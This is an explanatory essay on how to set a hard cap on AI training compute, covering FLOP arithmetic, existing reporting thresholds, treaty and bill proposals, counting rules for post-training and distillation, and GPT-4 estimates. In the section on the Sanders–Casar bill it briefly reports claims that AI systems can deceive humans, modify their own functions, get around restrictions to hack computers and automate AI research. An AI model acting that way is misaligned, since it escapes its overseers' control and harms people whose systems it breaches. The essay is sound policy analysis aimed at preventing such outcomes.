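# How to Choose the Level of a Hard Cap on AI Training Compute

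## What a hard training-compute cap is and what levels have been proposed

A hard training-compute cap forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. No licence is available for training above the cap, and training below it remains subject to any other applicable laws. Since 2023, campaign groups, researchers and several model treaties have proposed such caps, mostly to keep companies and governments from building superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it. Most of the proposed caps lie between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, so the highest of these allows about a thousand times as much computation as the lowest.

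People who propose a cap worry about what the finished model will be able to do, and they care about the computation used to train it, or "compute", only as a sign of that ability. Regulators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but they can count compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the usual case for doing so. More training compute tends to go with more ability, a developer can estimate the total before the run starts, and an outside party such as a cloud company can check it without learning the developer's secrets. The link to ability rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. The link is fairly loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They defend compute thresholds as a trigger for oversight, which is much less restrictive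 than a ban.

### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or addition, on numbers that the computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it, and a training cap limits this total. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse, partly because some writers use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

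The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^24, which some documents write as 1e24, is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the total by ten.

There are two standard ways to work out the total for a training run. One starts from the model. A language model is made up of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual approximation is:

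training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the parameter count should include only the active ones.

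The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved

The last factor accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data and for each other, because of which a real run never reaches the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet.

For a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the first formula gives 6 × (10^9) × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The developer might have trained it for 120,000 seconds (a little over 33 hours) on eight Nvidia A100s, data-centre chips with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s each, and achieved 40% of that peak. The second formula would then give 8 × 120,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4, which is also about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

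The two answers match by construction in this example. For real runs they can differ, usually because of the share of peak performance the chips reach. Heim and Koessler illustrate the hardware method with a single A100 running for a week, which they put at 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. That figure assumes the chip runs at full speed all week. At 40% of peak, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

Which formula is more useful depends on who is counting. The developer knows the exact number of parameters and tokens. An inspector or a cloud company may see only how many chips ran and for how long, but can calculate an upper limit on total compute by assuming the chips ran at full speed. In the example above, that limit would be 3 × 10^20 FLOP, two and a half times the true figure.

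There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and people also disagree about whether to count post-training (further training after the main run). Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little because the compute of the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year, which soon outweighs any error of this size. That seems right for their purpose, but a hard cap needs a more precise method. If a developer trains right up to the cap, an error of two and a half times determines whether the run is legal, so the text of the cap has to specify the formula as well as the number.

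The same arithmetic can be applied to the proposed levels. A thousand A100s at 40% of peak would need about three months to reach 10^24 FLOP, and reaching 10^27 in the same time would take a million of them. At the example's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, while 10^27 is enough for about 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. The model grows only about 32-fold when compute grows a thousandfold, because the amount of training text grows by the same factor as the model.

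### Reporting thresholds in law

Several laws and bills already set reporting thresholds for training compute. Training above these thresholds remains lawful but triggers duties such as notice or testing.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware against attack. A provider that meets these obligations may still train larger models.

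In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies training models with more compute than that had to tell the US government about their training plans, describe how they protected the finished model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with the same 10^26 figure, but the governor vetoed it.

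Senate bill S. 2938, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, comes closer to a prohibition. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, it covers any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But the condition applies to deployment and requires only that the developer take part in the tests, so a company that did could train at any scale. The bill's last recorded action is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

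Legislators have already accepted these reporting thresholds, but errors in setting the number would have more serious consequences if one were reused as a cap. If a harmless model lands above a reporting threshold, its developer has to run some tests and file paperwork, whereas a cap would prevent the model from being built. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because one that falls below a reporting threshold may still come under other laws, while a cap that allows it has failed at its only purpose.

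Heim and Koessler concede that a low threshold will catch too many models and a high one too few. They accept this because their threshold only selects models for further scrutiny. Capability tests then determine which precautions the developer must take, and the regulator can later lift any that prove unnecessary. A hard cap has no such second stage, because nobody may train the models whose tests might have shown that the cap was too strict.

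The legal thresholds are also meant to limit the burden of compliance, a concern that has little to do with danger. Training runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold puts the paperwork on a few rich companies and spares universities and small firms. That is a sensible way to decide who must report, but it gives no reason to think that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is safe or that one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is not.

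At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs become ten times larger in about 20 months, so more runs exceed any fixed threshold over time. Under a reporting rule, this means more reports, but a ban at 10^25 FLOP would forbid anyone from training from scratch the kind of model that companies have been selling since 2023.

### The proposals

*Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (July 2023) is an early plan to add a prohibition above a reporting threshold. The London AI company Conjecture addressed it to a new British government body. Training runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" of compute would face monitoring, reporting and audits, and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be "prohibited by default". Conjecture gave no FLOP figure for either threshold. It argued for stopping training, not just release, because tests of a finished model reveal only the abilities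 that testers happen to find, and because once the model exists, someone can steal or leak it, the developer can use it internally, or it can turn up in a country with laxer rules. These objections also apply to S. 2938, whose condition is on deployment. Conjecture would relax the prohibition if developers produced credible plans for predicting and controlling what their systems can do, and would allow both thresholds to come down as algorithms improve.

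In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compared draft treaties and found that their compute thresholds are generally lower than those in legislation. They list thresholds of 10^21 FLOP for Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10^23 for Tolga Bilge, 10^24 for Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 for the campaign group PauseAI.

Most of the proposed levels are thresholds at which regulation would start, rather than caps, and any bans apply at higher levels. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, for instance, begins to regulate at 10^21 FLOP and prohibits development above 10^24. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals with up to three layers: oversight in the lowest, training only by a single international institution in the next, and a ban on all training in the top.

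Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) sets one cap for private companies and a higher one for everyone. Companies could not train models above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the strictest figure in the usual range. Above that level, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models, and it would also research how to make AI safe. Even the laboratory would have to stop at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 250 times the company cap. Scholefield and colleagues report both numbers without a derivation. The higher cap is just above the common outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Bilge may have started from that estimate, but this is a guess. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) similarly reserves everything above 10^24 FLOP for a multinational consortium.

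Miotti and Bilge then joined Dave Kasten and James Newport to write *A Narrow Path* (2024), the plan of the campaign group ControlAI. It takes the risk of human extinction from AI as given and seeks to hold it off for at least 20 years through coordination between countries, without one power imposing its will on the rest. Scholefield and colleagues report that the four considered measuring the number of parameters but preferred training compute because it is easier to monitor. The first formula above gives another reason. A cap on parameters alone would let a developer train a model of the same size on ten times as much text, using ten times the compute. Miotti and colleagues were more hopeful than Heim and Koessler about measuring the amount and quality of training data, but left that for later work.

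*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mainly describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of mechanisms for enforcing a pause through limits built into chips, registers of chip owners, and controls on chip export and production. It mentions 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for the capacity of a computing cluster, but only as examples of thresholds that regulatory proposals often cite. A cluster of that capacity would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours at peak speed, or in just under three days at 40% of peak, so a limit on cluster size would not enforce the limit on training.

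Al Ramiah and colleagues give reasons close to Conjecture's for limiting compute: tests for dangerous abilities cannot detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, whereas a compute limit applies before the model exists. They would still use tests to help revise the threshold. An expert panel would track a broad set of benchmarks and adjust the threshold when a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. For example, if the new model needed a third of the compute, the panel might cut the threshold to a third of its previous level. They admit that they do not know which benchmarks would be suitable, and they want a substantial safety margin until the science of testing improves.

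Scholefield and colleagues' review recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which is softer than a cap. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit where two of the three authors work, adds that the treaty should ideally cover military as well as civilian models and would need both the United States and China to be effective.

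This arrangement avoids having to name in advance the level at which AI becomes dangerous, which is an advantage because so little is known about that level. But the decision to pause then depends entirely on the institutes' tests, and the review quotes the UK's institute as warning that such tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. A pause that waits for proof of unacceptable risk could easily come late, which tends to be why people want a hard cap.

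A prominent American proposal from 2026 would ban artificial superintelligence without setting a compute figure. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the bill on September 23, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by what they can do. One test is whether a system matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Another is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

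A definition like this targets the danger directly, which a FLOP count cannot do. But developers often can't tell beforehand whether a training run would be legal, because they can find out what the model can do only by training it. The bill would also pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Someone would have to decide which projects count as advanced, and a compute threshold is one obvious way to do that, but the summary doesn't give one.

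The March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a March 2026 bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the letter. PauseAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP also refers to GPT-4. Aguirre (2023), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks, and his later essay *Keep the Future Human* works through an example at 10^27 FLOP. The strictest recent treaty draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. It would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and forbid those above 10^24 FLOP.

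*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes a cap that rises each year instead of staying at a fixed level. The cap would grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year, which means multiplying by about 1.6. The paper gives the past trend as roughly 0.5 OOMs a year, or a multiple of about 3.2, so the cap would slow the growth of training runs without ever stopping it.

| Date | Proposal | Level above which training stops | Method behind it |
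|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* letter | "more powerful than GPT-4"; no FLOP figure | An existing model |
| July 2023 | Conjecture | "Horizon Threshold"; no FLOP figure | Second tier above an oversight threshold |
| October 2023 | Miotti and Wasil | 10^24, except for an international consortium | Margin below the frontier |
| November 2023 | Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10^24 | Margin below the frontier |
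| 2024 | PauseAI | 10^25 | An existing model |
| By March 2025 | TAISC draft treaty | 10^23 outside a joint laboratory; 2.5 × 10^25 for everyone | No derivation reported |
| March 2025 | Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | No automatic stop | Safety institutes' judgement of risk |
| 2025 | Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | Worked example, with a separate limit on inference |
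| September 2025 | Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10^25, as an example | Taken from regulatory proposals |
| November 2025 | MIRI | 10^24 | Margin below the frontier |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | No FLOP figure in the summary | Definition by capability |

The proposals in the table are not all independent. Miotti and Wasil account for two of the three entries at 10^24. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, co-wrote the Compute Pause Button paper, which also borrowed its 10^25 figure. A number's recurrence is therefore weak evidence that it is right. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs would take about five years to grow from 10^24 to 10^27.

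## Deciding what the cap must prevent and which computation counts

Before choosing a number, anyone drafting a cap has to decide what kind of AI it should prevent and which operations count towards the total. Either decision can change the appropriate number by a factor of ten or more.

### Three possible aims

The narrowest aim is to prevent superintelligence and allow everything short of it. A drafter might also want to prevent human-level general AI, or to stop AI from advancing beyond present models. The more a drafter wants to prevent, the lower the cap has to be.

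The level of the cap depends heavily on what it must prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best existing model took 10^26 FLOP to train, that human-level general AI would take 10^27, and that superintelligence would take 10^29. A drafter worried only about superintelligence could allow any run below 10^29. Preventing human-level AI would require a cap of 10^27, a hundred times lower. Freezing AI at its current level would require a cap somewhat below 10^26, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. Nobody knows the real values of the two higher figures, so choosing an aim does not by itself determine the cap.

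MIRI's goal is to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the threshold should allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. MIRI thinks setting it too low would give up a huge amount of value. MIRI also worries about some systems short of superintelligence, especially AI that could do AI research by itself. If many people had such a system, inspectors would find it harder to enforce the agreement's restrictions on research.

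MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below today's frontier, even though MIRI does not think today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense. It hopes the dangerous level is higher than anything yet built but doesn't know how much higher, so it keeps the cap below the frontier as a precaution. Someone who wanted a freeze could have chosen the same number. But if evidence later showed that larger models were safe, MIRI would have a reason to raise the cap that the supporter of a freeze would not share.

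The danger MIRI wants to prevent is also closer if it includes automated AI research. MIRI thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research on its own within a couple of years, and OpenAI has said it plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI within research and development. That is still some way from AI doing research alone, but a drafter who wants to prevent an automated researcher may have to set the cap close to the compute used to train existing models.

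In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) aims to prevent human-level general AI. Because "human-level" leaves open which humans and which abilities, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system whose autonomy, generality and intelligence all match or exceed those of the most capable humans. Many of his objections would apply even if developers could make such a system reliably do what people want. It could still replace most workers in cognitive jobs, concentrate power in a few companies, or lead rival states to fight over a decisive advantage. Solving the control problem would therefore not make the cap unnecessary for Aguirre, whereas MIRI wants to halt development only until it can be done safely.

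Aguirre accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to stop disruptive general AI, yet his worked example uses 10^27 FLOP, at the top of the usual range. This is probably because he does not rely on the cap alone. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, and require extensive safety guarantees before anyone builds the most capable ones.

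Unlike a count of operations, these other measures can distinguish a specialised biology model from an autonomous general-purpose agent, which may take the same compute to train. Aguirre wants people to keep building what he calls "Tool AI", meaning powerful systems that stay under human control and do not combine all three properties. A cap low enough to rule out general AI would also rule out large tools, unless the law made exceptions. *Article IV*, a draft treaty text with the same limits as MIRI's, would let the treaty's executive council authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP by a two-thirds vote, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

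A freeze on training would suit someone worried mainly about job loss, to use MIRI's example, because even a marginal improvement in AI could have a large effect on jobs. That person would also need limits on the use of AI. Under MIRI's agreement, people could keep using the models they already had, including those trained above the cap, and employers would presumably keep finding new tasks for those models.

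### Why limit compute when ability is the worry

All three aims concern what AI can do, and MIRI would ideally limit that directly. It limits compute instead because a model's abilities become clear only after training, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain.

A compute limit is also harder to break by accident than a limit on abilities, because developers choose how many operations to perform but do not fully control which abilities result.

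MIRI adds that tests often predict real-world behaviour poorly and tend to miss the effects of AI's wider interactions, so a company and a regulator could honestly disagree about whether a finished model had crossed a capability line. They could also dispute the compute total, but mostly by a factor of two or three, and a precise counting rule could settle most of that disagreement.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

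The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines the AI it would ban by ability, and the exact wording affects which of the three aims the bill serves. Sanders's office announced the bill on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the short summary by Sanders and Casar covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance. News reports of the bill as introduced describe a slightly different test. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes one that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The difference may mean little, since reporters paraphrase. But a ban that includes AI that matches people would prevent human-level AI,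 as Aguirre wants, while a ban only on AI that exceeds them would be closer to MIRI's aim.

The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" goes further than either. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, the first being the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed any of them, and the ban on deployment would cover a company's internal use.

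The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, and that they can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the listed traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, concludes that it would outlaw AI that leading companies have already developed. This seems right if the sponsors' description of current models is accurate. A bill presented as a ban on superintelligence would then be stricter than a freeze, because a freeze leaves existing models in use.

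The timing problem is also more serious when people can go to prison. The bill allows sentences of up to 20 years, and according to Reason its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A company training a large general-purpose model knows that one of the six traits might appear. A compute limit mostly avoids the question of whether going ahead anyway would count as reckless.

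In November 2026 Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. Reason notes that the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. So the narrower ban would still need a test to distinguish AI that is improving itself from AI that is merely helping engineers write code.

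The September bill does, however, use compute for its temporary pause. The short summary gives no figure, but Stan reports that a longer section-by-section summary defines the "advanced" systems to be paused as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as the EU AI Act. The pause would start immediately. When it ended, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the new department.

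In effect, the bill contains a hard cap at 10^25 operations that later turns into a licensing threshold. This makes sense because the pause has to work from the first day, before the department has any staff to test models, and a developer can check a planned run against 10^25 without the department's help.

### The objection that compute is a poor proxy

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. As Heim and Koessler summarise it, Hooker questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. MIRI cites the same critique when listing the weaknesses of its own approach. A model trained with better data and algorithms can outperform one trained with more compute. Researchers also understand much less about the effect of compute spent after the main training run than about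 the effect of compute spent during it. Technical questions about how to count compute remain unresolved.

Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds, which they would use only to select models for further tests. They say that risk estimates, capability tests and "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would all track risk more closely but are much harder to measure.

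This defence doesn't apply to a hard cap, because no later test can correct its errors. Their paper is therefore more useful to opponents of a cap than its title suggests.

MIRI replies instead that the link between compute and ability weakens largely because algorithms and data keep improving. Its proposed agreement would restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Monitors would probably check runs above 10^22 FLOP against a list of algorithms that existed before the agreement. If the algorithms stayed the same, compute would be a better guide to ability.

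That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the cap depend on a second ban that is harder to enforce, since research on algorithms can leave far less physical evidence than a large training run. MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble that nobody can train superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data available before the agreement, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even for someone who has done illicit research since. A country that capped compute but did not restrict research could not give Hooker this answer.

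Supporters of a cap can also answer critics that compute does not need to rank models correctly by risk, as long as every model below the cap is safe enough. Heim and Koessler warn, however, that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they expect other laws to deal with some of these. Those laws may be enough for a narrow model that helps with a particular crime, but they would help little if the small model were superintelligent.

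### Which operations count

The simplest rule counts only pre-training, the large main run. Heim and Koessler recommend it for reporting thresholds. They argue that scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute, so there is no empirical basis for adding other kinds. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Measuring it would also be impractical, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

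These figures date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after the main run. Even on the old figures, a hard cap that ignored post-training would let a developer stop the main run just below the cap and then use as much compute as it liked for further training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such training can be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute.

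Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, counts computation more broadly, including all activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that another AI model produces). Counting all of this closes the gap but creates a problem for people who modify other people's models. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP under a cap of 10^25. A second company that added 2 × 10^23 FLOP would break the law, possibly without knowing how much compute the original developer had used.

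MIRI avoids this by giving post-training its own limit of 10^23 FLOP, so the company doing the post-training needs to know only its own total. The separate limit also allows some post-training of old models already over the main cap, which a single combined total would forbid. The allowance is 10% of the main run for a new model at the 10^24 FLOP cap but only 0.2% for an old model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the largest existing models could change relatively little.

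*Article IV* prohibits "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP. Read literally, this would let a company do five successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model, for a total of 4.5 × 10^23. Preventing that would require a limit on each model's cumulative post-training, and then the second company would again need to know what others had done before it.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Deciding which computation to count is harder here because the student benefits from the computation that went into the teacher, but little of it appears in the student's own training run.

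Aguirre would count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the total of any student distilled from it. His method traces a graph of all the computations that could have affected a model's output.

A draft set of rules from 2023 takes a similar approach in more detail. A run's total would count all the computation in its history, including the training of any base model it started from, any model that might have written some of its training data, and those models' own predecessors, back to before September 2021. Like Conjecture's plan from the same year, the draft has a Frontier threshold and a Horizon threshold. Above the Frontier threshold, government or international inspectors would have to oversee the run, could pause it at any time, and would have a fixed share of its compute for tests during the run. Above the Horizon threshold, the run would be forbidden unless a supermajority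 of an expert board and every country or other party to the rules agreed to an exception.

The choice between these rules can decide whether a model is legal. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, and a student is trained with 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a teacher that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If both models had 20 training tokens per parameter, as in the earlier examples, the student has about 90 billion parameters and learns from 1.8 trillion tokens, and the teacher has about 650 billion parameters. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so if the teacher generated all of the student's training text, it used 2 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (1.8 × 10^12), or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

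| What the rule counts | Student's total | Under a cap of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training run | 10^24 FLOP | Legal |
| The run plus the generation of its training text | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Legal |
| The run, the generated text and the teacher's training | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Illegal, at more than five times the cap |

Nobody could lawfully train this teacher under the cap, so it would have to be an older model or come from a country outside the agreement. Older models matter because many companies already have one. Article IV does not mention a teacher's compute, and MIRI's agreement lets people keep their existing models, so a developer could apparently use one that exceeds the cap to teach new models that stay just within it. The monitors would still have to approve each run.

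Full counting can also make a model illegal because another lawful model was used to train it. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, two models that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would be legal. If one were then used to help train the other, the second model's total would rise to at least 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the cap.

Nobody can compare two caps without knowing which computation counts toward each one. For the student model in the example, a 10^25 cap with full counting is stricter than a 10^24 cap that covers only the student's own run, because the model exceeds the first and stays within the second.

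Full counting may catch almost every developer. The web now contains much AI-written text, so a developer who trains on recent web pages learns from the outputs of many large models, usually without knowing which. The rule, taken literally, would add the training compute of all those models to the total. The 2023 draft exempts models that start from random numbers and learn only from data that provably existed before September 2021. This exemption is easy to apply, but developers who relied on it could not use the last five years of writing. A less drastic rule might count a teacher model only when the developer deliberately used its outputs, or when they made up more than a certain share of the training data. Either version would require inspectors to examine the data as well as the chips.

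How much an operation counts toward the cap can also depend on its number format. Chips can store each number in 4, 8, 16 or more bits, and operations on shorter numbers are faster but less precise. The 2023 draft therefore weights operations by format. An 8-bit operation counts as 1, a 4-bit operation as 0.7, a 16-bit operation as 1.2 and a 64-bit operation as 1.33. A run of 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^25 in 16-bit arithmetic and 7 × 10^24 in 4-bit, so under a cap of 10^25 only the 4-bit run would be legal. The draft treats the weights as negotiable and suggests basing them on training runs that differ only in number format.

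This adjustment matters much less than the treatment of teachers, because the largest weight is less than twice the smallest. Defining the cap in FLOP could leave a larger gap, since the term covers only floating-point arithmetic and computers can also calculate with whole numbers. Heim and Koessler prefer the term "operations" because the arithmetic used in AI training could change. A cap should also count operations, or a developer might escape it by changing the number format.

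### Limiting how fast a model may run

All the rules so far limit the computation used to make a model. Aguirre would also limit inference, the computation used to run a finished model, to 10^20 FLOP/s. He wants the training cap to keep AI from becoming too powerful and the inference cap to keep it from operating too quickly. He argues that a superintelligent system might think hundreds of times faster than a person, and that many such systems could work together more effectively than any human organisation.

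A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is generous for a single model. The earlier formula gave about 2.9 trillion parameters for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 5.8 × 10^12 FLOP, so the limit allows about 17 million tokens a second, compared with perhaps four for a person talking quickly. If the limit applied to each copy of a model separately, it would hardly restrict anyone, and a company could still run a very large group of copies together.

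If the limit applied to all copies of a model combined, it could affect ordinary services. Seventeen million tokens a second is about 1.5 trillion a day, or 1,500 a day for each of a billion users. The law would have to state whether the limit applied to this combined total, and perhaps treat a million separate conversations differently from a million copies working on one project.

A limit on running speed also does not limit total computation. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a model would use 10^27 FLOP in a little under four months, as much as its entire training in Aguirre's example. If it spent that time writing training data for a successor, a rule that counted only the successor's own training run would include none of this computation.

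## Setting the cap by the compute of an existing model

Drafters can set the cap at the estimated training compute of a model that people have already used without disaster. This requires no theory of how much compute superintelligence would take, and no company has to give up a product it already sells. But the method assumes that someone can estimate the compute reasonably well, and that other models trained with the same amount will be about as safe as that model.

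Most proposals of this kind start from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without disclosing its size or its training compute.

### From "more powerful than GPT-4" to a number

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out eight days after GPT-4 and eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, to be imposed by governments if the laboratories did not adopt it quickly. It gave no compute figure and did not define "powerful". It came closest to doing so when it quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and replied that this point had arrived.

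The vagueness did little harm for a six-month pause. Training methods improve by a limited amount in six months, so the models trained with more compute than GPT-4 would mostly have been the same models that were more capable than GPT-4. Over several years, better methods can produce a more capable model with less compute, so a treaty meant to last for decades has to specify whether it forbids exceeding GPT-4's compute or its capability.

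PauseAI (2024) proposes banning the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. The proposal, dated October 9, 2024 and still current on PauseAI's website in May 2026, treats a system as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of three conditions: it has more than 10^12 parameters, it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or it has "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4". PauseAI adds that guaranteeing safety may never be possible, in which case the ban would be permanent.

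GPT-4 seems to exceed two of these limits. Leaked figures put it at about 1.8 trillion parameters, and the usual estimate of its training compute is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that repeated OpenAI's training run would therefore violate a rule that is supposed to allow anything up to GPT-4. PauseAI doesn't explain the choice in its proposal. It may have rounded down to be cautious, or just wanted a round number.

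The limits on parameters and compute are also poorly matched. If a model uses all its parameters for every token and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, training it at 10^12 parameters would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers scaling up such models would therefore reach the compute limit long before the parameter limit. The parameter limit matters mainly for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters that uses 30 billion of them at a time and trains on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of PauseAI's compute limit, but the model would still be illegal because it has too many parameters.

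### How much compute GPT-4 took

OpenAI has not confirmed any figure for GPT-4, so outsiders have had to work from leaks and reports. A leaked description gives about 280 billion active parameters and about 13 trillion training tokens. The token count includes repeats, since OpenAI apparently used the text twice and the code four times. The first formula then gives:

6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

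With all 1.8 trillion parameters, the answer would be 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than six times too high.

The leak has at least one error. It lists about 560 trillion operations per generated token, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters makes 560 billion. This looks like a unit error and doesn't affect the training estimate, which uses only the parameter and token counts. But it suggests that whoever wrote the description didn't check it very carefully.

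For the hardware method, reports from early 2023 gave OpenAI about 25,000 A100s. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts the length of the run at 90 to 100 days. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used in AI, large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of peak. Taking 95 days:

25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed

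At 30% of peak, this becomes 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50%, 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Using 90 days for the low end and 100 days for the high end widens the range slightly, to between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

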